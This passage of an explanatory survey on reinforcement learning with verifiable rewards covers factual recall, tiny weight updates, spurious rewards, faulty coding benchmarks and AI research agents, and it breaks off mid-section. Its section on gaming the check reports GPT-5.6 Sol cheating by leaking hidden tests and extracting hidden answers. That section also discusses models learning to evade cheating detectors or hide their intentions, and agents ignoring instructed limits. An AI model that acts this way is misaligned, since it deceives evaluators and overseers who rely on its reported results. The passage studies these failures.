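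Two smaller checks on ordinary tasks are consistent with the controlled experiments. In a pilot on benchmarks where a model calls outside software tools, He and colleagues found preliminary signs that training on single calls again carries over poorly to tasks that combine them. Kong and colleagues compared two released versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 643 mathematics problems, labelling the skill used at each step. The version with more reinforcement learning combined skills in a wider variety of short sequences. But the researchers didn't control how either version was trained, so they can't tell whether the additional reinforcement learning caused the difference.

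## Tests of factual knowledge, weight changes and random rewards

A model can sometimes build a new skill from operations it already knows, but it can't work out an arbitrary fact that way. For example, it can't deduce the day diplomats signed a treaty from other facts about the treaty. If scores on factual questions rise after RLVR, the model may have learned new facts, or it may have become better at retrieving facts it learned in pretraining.

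### Learning a date from right-or-wrong marks

Suppose a model knows the year of a treaty but has no information about the day, so there are 365 candidates. If the verifier marks the first guess wrong, 364 remain. A person who kept a list of failed guesses would need 183 guesses on average to find the date, whereas someone who read it in a sentence would need none.

GRPO is slower still, because a group of wrong guesses doesn't change the model, which remains just as likely to repeat them. With 16 random guesses per group, 4.3% of groups contain the right day, so the first success takes about 23 groups on average. Training then makes that date more likely, and the model can eventually learn it. If the year is also unknown but falls within a known span of two centuries, there are about 73,000 possible dates, and the average wait for the first correct guess rises to about 4,600 groups.

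Retrieval is much easier. If the model read the date in pretraining and gives it 2% of the time, 28% of groups contain it. Researchers can find out whether training improves retrieval by testing the model on facts that never came up during reinforcement learning. The model can't have learned those facts from the verifier, so any improvement must come from something it already had.

### Recall before and after training

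In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions without written reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training. A 72-billion-parameter judge model marked the answers right or wrong.

| Question set | Llama 3.1, 8B | OLMo 2, 7B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
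| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Reinforcement learning improved recall on every set except SimpleQA, whose questions the models could rarely answer before training. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers helped much less than reinforcement learning on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, but came within 2 points of it on PopQA for all three models.

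Part of the gain may come from answers that were easier to mark. In a check of 200 answers, people agreed with the judge on 89% of those given before training and 95% of those given after. Every disagreement was a correct answer that the judge had marked wrong. If those rates are typical, about 6 points of the measured gain came from the judge recognizing more of the correct answers. The gain also depended heavily on the choice of reward. When the reward required an exact text match, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by only 1.4 to 3.7 points. The researchers attribute this to exact matching rejecting correct answers with different wording, which makes rewards too rare.

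To see which facts the models recovered, Yang, Zang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. On the Natural Questions dataset, training corrected about 52% of initially wrong answers to questions with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6 to 13% when no sample was correct. The models may already have stored the facts in that last group too, since 128 samples can easily miss a rare answer. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones, which would be expected if training had mostly made stored facts easier to retrieve.

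The most useful training questions were also those that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced, on average, 83% of the gain from training on all the data. Training on a same-sized set of questions that the model usually answered correctly produced 31%. The model still occasionally answered the hard questions correctly during training, and it could learn from each success.

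In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before answering, on TriviaQA. They gave full reward for an exact match and half for an answer that contained the right text. Exact-match accuracy rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. On a looser measure, where any reply containing the right answer counts as correct, accuracy rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%, so most of the 27-point gain came from putting answers in the expected form. Accuracy on the looser measure also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which the model hadn't trained on. The reasoning didn't obviously improve, and in many of the newly correct cases the model just reached the right answer sooner.

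### Finding a fact through its neighbours

Reasoning can help a model recall some facts step by step. In a standard list of medical codes, 57.95 stands for replacing a urinary catheter. A model that can't recall this directly may find the answer by recalling the chapter, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) found that released reasoning models were usually better at such questions than ordinary instruction-tuned models. On a multiple-choice test of medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% and DeepSeek-V3, its instruction-tuned counterpart, scored 54.1%. When the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy of codes first, R1 scored 79.2% and V3 scored 71.7%, so V3 must have known many of the answers it had missed. But the two models differ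 in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

In a controlled experiment, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues searched a large body of text for the facts in PopQA and used the counts to estimate which ones a model had seen in pretraining. They trained the model on facts that never appeared in the text and tested it on common facts involving different kinds of relation. The model had got every fact in both sets wrong three times beforehand. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the common facts from 0% to 10.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model and to 7.05% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached less than 1% with either model.

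Some of that rise could be chance, because a model that gives the right answer 10% of the time will still miss it three times in a row 73% of the time. The poor result from supervised training suggests that this effect is small. The most important factor was how often the model generated new attempts to learn from. Fine-tuning on correct attempts from the original model reached 2.4%, while generating new attempts throughout training raised this to 9.6%, about as good as GRPO. Yang, Zang and colleagues also generated new attempts during this kind of fine-tuning but found it clearly worse than GRPO, so it is unsettled how much learning from failures helps.

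These studies give good evidence that RLVR can improve retrieval, but they don't test whether it can store a new fact, because the test facts never appear in training. The training questions would be a better place to look. In *Beyond Reasoning*, rewards on questions with no correct answer in 128 samples started near zero and rose steadily. The paper attributes this to knowledge the model already had but struggled to retrieve, but a model that guessed some answers by luck and then remembered them would produce the same curve.

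Supplying missing knowledge during training hasn't clearly solved the problem either. Yang, whose study of 20 released models separated finishing from reliability, also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved. He tried five ways of supplying the physical set-up that its solutions lacked. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but he couldn't show that it improved performance on new problems more than plain RLVR did. The run was small, so a larger one might turn out differently.

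### How much of the model has to change

If RLVR taught a model a large body of knowledge, the weights would need room to store it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how little room is enough. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds a small correction to each weight matrix:

$$\Delta W = v_1 M_1 + v_2 M_2 + \dots + v_u M_u, \qquad M_i = U\Sigma P_i V^\top.$$

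Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share. In the main experiments, the method used the two strongest directions of each matrix.

Thirteen such numbers take up 26 bytes. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 91% on GSM8K after GRPO training that changed only those numbers. How much it gained is unclear, because Morris and colleagues give its score before training as 76% in their text but 88.2% in one of their tables, which lists 76.0% for a smaller model. Their experiments with harder training problems are easier to interpret, and the table here shows the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

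| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

Training 196 numbers gave 87% of the gain from training every weight for the instruction-tuned model, but only 29% for the mathematics model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With supervised training, 120 numbers brought the instruction-tuned Qwen model to 84% on GSM8K, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier argument that a verifier provides far less information than a demonstration.

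Such small updates can't store many facts. Specifying one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so 26 bytes could store at most 24 arbitrary dates. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

But a small change can produce behaviour that a system has never shown before. Changing one character in a sorting program can make it sort from largest to smallest. The program already contained nearly everything it needed to do this, but its earlier outputs wouldn't have shown that. Similarly, a 26-byte update is too small to store many new facts, but the model may still have learned to combine its existing operations in a new way. The result also shows only that a tiny update is enough for these benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR, which can change every weight, may do more.

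Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by a group led by Sagnik Mukherjee that ordinary reinforcement learning makes small and relatively sparse updates, concentrated in subnetworks of the model. A sparse update can still have a lot of capacity, since 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 70 million weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that RLVR mostly avoids the principal directions, those in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. TinyLoRA works only within those directions and still raises scores, so improvement doesn't require avoiding them.

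Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for changes in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Supervised fine-tuning brought many new heads into use, and most of them stayed active. GRPO brought in fewer, and the set kept changing as the reward rose and fell. The researchers conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways, but switching off the new heads gave mixed results. In a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, it lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In a 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

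Yiping Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that RLVR on a single problem could greatly improve a model's mathematics. One problem can't contain the methods needed for hundreds of others, but the model writes new attempts at it throughout training, which can strengthen a general habit such as checking its work or putting the answer in a box. A benchmark score alone doesn't show which habit changed, or whether the model also became better at carrying out its methods.

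### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the link between reward and correctness. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with different rewards, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
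| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. The wrong answers were ones the model had favoured in earlier attempts.

The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with rewards for wrong answers and, less reliably, with random rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse under both. The two OLMo models improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer. Training on a single problem also worked well for Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed for the other families.

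Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code in its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to roughly 90% or more.

The habit of writing code probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The two accuracies imply a starting score of 49.4%. If the model had written code every time and each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen by 11.5 points to 60.9%. The gain with random rewards was 21.4 points, so the rest must come from other changes, such as more consistent formatting or fewer careless errors.

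Random rewards can strengthen a habit even though the upward and downward pushes might be expected to cancel out. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one batch of attempts can move a token's probability. With a common setting, once the probability reaches 0.8 or 1.2 times its old value, further pushes in the same direction have no effect. A token that starts at 90% can reach the lower limit of 72% but not the upper limit, which would be 108%, so clipping can block downward pushes but not upward ones. Over many random pushes, likely tokens tend to become more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are.

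### Contamination and weak baselines

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. A group led by Mingqi Wu argued in 2025 that such contamination makes reinforcement learning results on Qwen unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

Results on newer problems partly fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems date from after the model's training data, correct-answer rewards did clearly better than other kinds of reward, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But writing code could also help less on harder or less familiar problems, so this comparison can't show whether the gains came from memorized answers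 or from the habit of writing code.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt, such as one with worked examples. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. If that figure is in percentage points, it nearly equals the gain from random rewards.

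The effect of random rewards is not unique to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 on synthetic grade-school problems. Early checkpoints barely improved with any reward, but later ones improved when the reward depended on the correct answer. Some runs that started from mid-training checkpoints also reached high accuracy with random rewards. Because the problems were synthetic, memorized test answers are a less likely explanation. The model's response to random rewards seems to depend on what it has already learned, and a fully trained Qwen model may simply have learned more.

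Random rewards are a useful control. If they raise a score as much as correct rewards do, the experiment gives no evidence that the model learned from having its correct answers rewarded. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running this comparison routinely. Correct rewards can still help more than random ones. They beat random rewards by 7.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they were the only kind that clearly helped the OLMo models.

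### Changing only how the model is sampled

Karan and Du (2025) recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning without changing the model's weights. Their method, power sampling, takes the base model's probability for each complete answer, raises it to a power and rescales the results, so that likely answers become much more likely. It needs no verifier or training.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with step A 60% of the time and step B 40%. Step A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 6%. Step B has only one, so its complete answer has a probability of 40%. If lowering the temperature raises the probabilities of the first step to the fourth power, the model chooses A 84% of the time. If power sampling raises the probabilities of complete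 answers to the fourth power, the model chooses B 99.5% of the time. Power sampling can therefore favour a less likely first step when it leads to a more likely complete answer.

If power sampling works as well as reinforcement learning on a benchmark, the base model could already write the solutions and tended to give correct ones higher probability than wrong ones. That result doesn't show that every gain from RLVR comes from solutions the base model could already write. Power sampling will lower accuracy whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong.

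Yang, Zang and colleagues took the most common of 32 answers from the model before reinforcement learning. This method also relies on the model's own preferences, but on factual recall it barely improved accuracy. For many questions, the model gave the right answer at least once but gave a wrong one more often. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more, probably because the reward depended on which answer was true.

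## Tasks whose reward is hard to specify, and how deployed models fare on them

Unlike factual questions, much of the work people want from language models has no true answer that a judge can compare with the model's. The reason the reward is hard to specify differs from task to task.

### Where the reward goes missing

Readers disagree about what makes a good novel. Two careful critics can rank the same ten manuscripts in opposite orders without either being wrong, so a program that scored novels would have to reflect somebody's taste.

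Specialists share a rough standard for judging research plans, but few other people can apply it, and specialists apply it inconsistently. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, measured this inconsistency in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A model trained on such decisions would learn partly from random differences between committees.

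A company that adopts a new business strategy finds out whether the strategy made money only years later, and only for the one strategy it tried. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, but the company can't repeat those years with a different strategy.

Tests measure only part of what makes code good. They don't measure whether another programmer could safely change it later, so a tidy solution and a tangled one earn the same reward if both pass.

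In other cases the outcome is clear but credit assignment is hard. If a sales agent wins a contract after 200 emails, calls and meetings, the win doesn't show which of them mattered. Averaging over many attempts would help, but a sales team may close only a few dozen large contracts a year, each with a different customer.

Waiting long enough would settle whether the strategy made money. It wouldn't settle what makes a novel good.

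### Does ease of checking decide ease of training?

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to check. A task is easy to check, in his sense, if it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
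2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The score can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

When these conditions hold, training can take many steps and each step provides a lot of signal. Tasks vary greatly in how long checking an answer takes compared with producing one. Checking a finished Sudoku takes far less time than solving it, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

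Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests lets a reviewer check code without reading it.

Here is roughly how his conditions apply to the examples above, with a competition problem for comparison.

| Task | Agreed standard | Quick check | Many checks at once | Score tracks quality | Score ranks attempts |
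|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problem with an answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Right or wrong only |
| Novel | No | No | No | Depends on the reader | Only by taste |
| Research plan | Roughly, among specialists | No | No | Weakly | Roughly |
| Business strategy | Yes, profit | No | No | Weakly, because of luck | Yes |
| Maintainable code, scored by tests | Only for what the tests cover | Yes | Yes | Partly | By tests passed |
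| Winning a contract | Yes | No | A few | Weakly | Won or lost only |

The claim gives sensible predictions for the novel, the research plan and the strategy, which fail most of the conditions. It is less helpful for maintainable code, where training on tests is easy but the tests cover only part of the aim. Wei's own example has the same problem. He says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, although it took engineers years to write, but a layperson who sees the photos load still can't tell whether the passwords are safe.

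None of the five conditions addresses how to tell which action produced a result. An eight-hour computer task that ends with an instant, perfect check meets the first four, but its thousands of steps still share a single pass or fail. Karpathy's shorter list from November 2025, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, accounts better for the business strategy example. Karpathy says a model can practise a task if it can start again from the beginning, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. A company couldn't repeat its five years even if somebody found a way to forecast its profits in seconds.

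Easy checking also isn't enough if every attempt fails, as the controlled experiments showed. A program can check a password of twelve random letters instantly, but there are about 95 million billion possibilities and a near miss gets no reward. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples to get a graded score, but this doesn't help when every result is zero.

His historical evidence is also one-sided. He notes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people proposed. But he says benchmarks that fail those conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains very few hard-to-check tasks, so it can't show that progress on them was slower.

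Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has produced several mathematical and operational improvements. It has a language model propose programs and keeps the ones that score well. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one, meets all five conditions. AlphaEvolve's results are good evidence of what a search can do with a reliable check, but weaker evidence about training, because the aim was to solve one problem once and the skill didn't have to carry over to others.

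### Tests that reject correct work

Even tasks that look easy to check can be checked incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the project's code and has to write a change. The change must pass hidden tests, some of which failed before the original fix and others of which check that existing features still work. Three software engineers had vetted each task.

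OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes another review of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for features the task description never mentioned. The remaining 7 had other problems.

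The 59.4% fault rate covers only the 138 tasks o3 found hardest, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the 500 would be faulty.

One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer had chosen but the description didn't mention, so a working solution with any other name failed. Another task came from a change that had fixed three separate issues, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

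Such faults would do more harm in training than in a benchmark. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fix the diagram tool correctly, but only two happen to use the name the tests require. GRPO would make those two more likely and the other six less likely, so the model would learn to guess what the tests expect.

A model can also pass a faulty test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the project in question, and predicted that hidden tests would check for it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce details of the original fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the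 AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, because contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. However, anyone can inspect the faulty tests, and OpenAI's own model was also exposed to the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken. A separate review by software engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they could have missed broken tasks that the filter didn't flag.

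Some of these tests had the opposite fault and let incomplete work pass. The best published score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but that was the main fault in only about 30 tasks in one review and 69 in the other. The remaining passes must have been on tasks with strict tests or misleading descriptions, so the score reflects not only programming ability but also guesses at unstated requirements and prior knowledge of the original fixes.

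### When the model games the check

A model can also pass a test by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

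The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

| How METR scores cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's outputs are the same in every row, yet the estimates differ by a factor of at least 24. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Leaving the attempts out may look like the neutral choice, but it removes all the data from several long tasks that tell METR the most, hence the enormous interval. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that this didn't change its conclusions.)

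The evaluation can't show that RLVR caused the cheating, because METR doesn't trace it to a particular stage of training and thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat. But the risk is serious, because an automatic verifier that checked only the final score would have accepted these attempts and, in training, rewarded them.

If developers penalize the cheating that a detector catches, the detector becomes part of the reward. Like tests for maintainable code, it covers only some of what people care about, so the model could still earn the full reward by cheating in ways the detector misses. METR similarly says it might become more concerned if a later model showed much less misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model could have learned to evade detection. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI doesn't train against the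 model's written reasoning, since such training could encourage the model to conceal its intentions.

### Comparing progress within AI research

Scores on different kinds of work are hard to compare. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, but there is no equivalent measure for novels, and nearly a third of the benchmark is faulty. AI research allows a fairer comparison because it includes both tasks that can be scored automatically and tasks that can't.

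Agents have done very well on the scored tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at optimizing the training of a small language model and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In both tasks, a program could measure every attempt, and the agent could keep whatever improved the score.

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents perform without such a number, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what is expected, for a type of model that works on tables. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, $3,000 of model credits, access to graphics processors and the open web, and eventually six days to write its own paper. The original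 authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete manuscripts. People had to fix only one technical fault for them, a bug in the software that ran the agent. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about technical errors had expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't resolve.

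The research decisions were much worse. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

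The writing was poor too. The organisers found the first versions so hard to follow that they asked for a more accessible rewrite, and both reviewers complained about the prose. David Africa described the personas paper as "dense and heavily hedged", a style that obscured what the agent had done. Its main text had no figures, compared with 15 in the human version. Because these were technical papers, they are only weak evidence of how well models write stories or letters.

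The result is only suggestive, because it rests on two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the question, while the agents had days. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same failings, so the choice of Opus 4.8 probably doesn't explain them.

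Other AI-written papers have done better. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A paper by Intology's Zochi got into the main programme of a leading language-processing conference, though people helped prepare it and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues put little weight on such acceptances, because reviewing is noisy and developers can submit many papers without mentioning the rejected ones.

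The missing reward doesn't fully explain what went wrong. Both agents exceeded a nine-page limit, ignored instructions about how long to explore, and left more than half of their model budget unspent despite encouragement to use it. A program can count pages and hours instantly, so by Wei's conditions these were the easy parts of the task. Some of the failures may have occurred because the project was long and the agents lost track of their instructions. If so, training on longer tasks could help, even without a better way to judge research.

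### Attention, data and measurement

In April 2026, Karpathy gave two reasons why models had improved so much at programming. Programming has explicit rewards, such as tests that pass or fail, whereas writing is much harder to judge. Programming is also worth more to business customers, so AI developers put the largest share of their effort into it. In a passage that Willison quoted, Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's voice assistant, which fumbles simple questions, with its best coding model, which can spend an hour restructuring a whole code base.

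That contrast doesn't isolate the effect of checkable rewards, because the two products used different models. Willison points out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024. The difference may have more to do with which product OpenAI had kept up to date than with checkable rewards.

Karpathy's two reasons, checkability and the developers' attention, are also hard to separate. In practice they tend to go together, since a company gets more from investing in tasks it can train on, though a summary of one of his interviews that MarketNews reprinted treats them as independent influences on ability. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by Patel, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for language models, for example to teach them to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. Nobody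 knows how good models would be at writing if as much money had gone into judging prose.

Training data can produce the same pattern without any reinforcement learning. *Jagged Intelligence*, an unofficial set of notes on Karpathy's views, gives a second-hand account of why chess ability jumped between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He says it happened largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess games to the data, though it looked like the result of a larger model. Chess is easy to check, so anyone who sorted tasks by checkability would have counted the jump as support for Wei.

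Progress on unverifiable tasks is also hard to measure. In a conference talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that AI is still much better at verifiable tasks than at others, and calls creativity the epitome of an unverifiable one. He is one of Kirgis's co-authors, so his opinion isn't wholly independent of Kirgis's. He adds that researchers don't know how to test creativity in AI, which makes a lack of progress hard to establish. A model could become twice as good at plotting novels without any benchmark recording it, whereas benchmarks quickly record gains in programming.

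A result from the same talk suggests that checkability isn't the only thing that determines how fast models improve. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and whether a small change in the environment disrupts it. An agent with 70% accuracy might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. The first agent is far more useful, but none of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished the two. A program can check consistency by running each task ten times and comparing the results. If consistency improved slowly, a likely reason is that few developers were measuring it, rather than that it was hard to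 check.

### Carry-over to tasks without a check

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is confident about AI progress on tasks that can be verified and slightly less confident about the rest. Early in 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years was 90%. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that there was a reliable path to AI doing these tasks, because he already saw models generalize substantially to them from tasks that can be verified.

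Patel objected that someone who expected models to generalize wouldn't need to stress verification so much, since people get good at both tasks that can be verified and tasks that can't. Amodei answered that generalization is a matter of degree. He worries that models could master everything checkable and transfer many of those skills to other tasks, but not enough to cover all of them.

He bases his argument on a parallel with pretraining. As he recalls, GPT-1 trained on a narrow set of texts, much of it fan fiction, and getting better at those didn't help much with other writing. Broad generalization came with GPT-2, which trained on text from across the internet. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same course, from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

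One difference weakens the parallel. GPT-2 got a training signal from every token of its wider range of text, in novels as much as in tax forms, but reinforcement learning gets no such signal from a novel. Adding more checkable tasks broadens the training but still leaves out tasks that can't be checked. The experiments with invented tasks also leave open whether gains carry over to those tasks. Practice at nesting string functions helped a model with Countdown puzzles, but a program can mark both. Amodei gave no measurements of the carry-over he described, and his company sells the models, though he can also see results that outsiders can't.

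If skills don't carry over far enough, developers can try to build a check where none exists. The research agents already had something similar, since they sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its objections overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that could reliably judge research might drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The most lenient of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, so using it as the reward would have trained the agents to produce more papers like them.

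## Training experiments with rubrics, judges and other substitute rewards

Researchers have tried several substitute rewards where no reliable automatic check exists. A language model can grade answers against written criteria, the reward can measure how strongly the reasoning points to a known good answer, or the model can be rewarded for agreeing with itself. GRPO needs only a score for each attempt, so it runs the same way with any of these. But the score may no longer track quality after hundreds of updates have pushed it up.

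### Marking against a list of criteria

A rubric reward starts from a list of criteria, each with a weight. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give a common version of the formula:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

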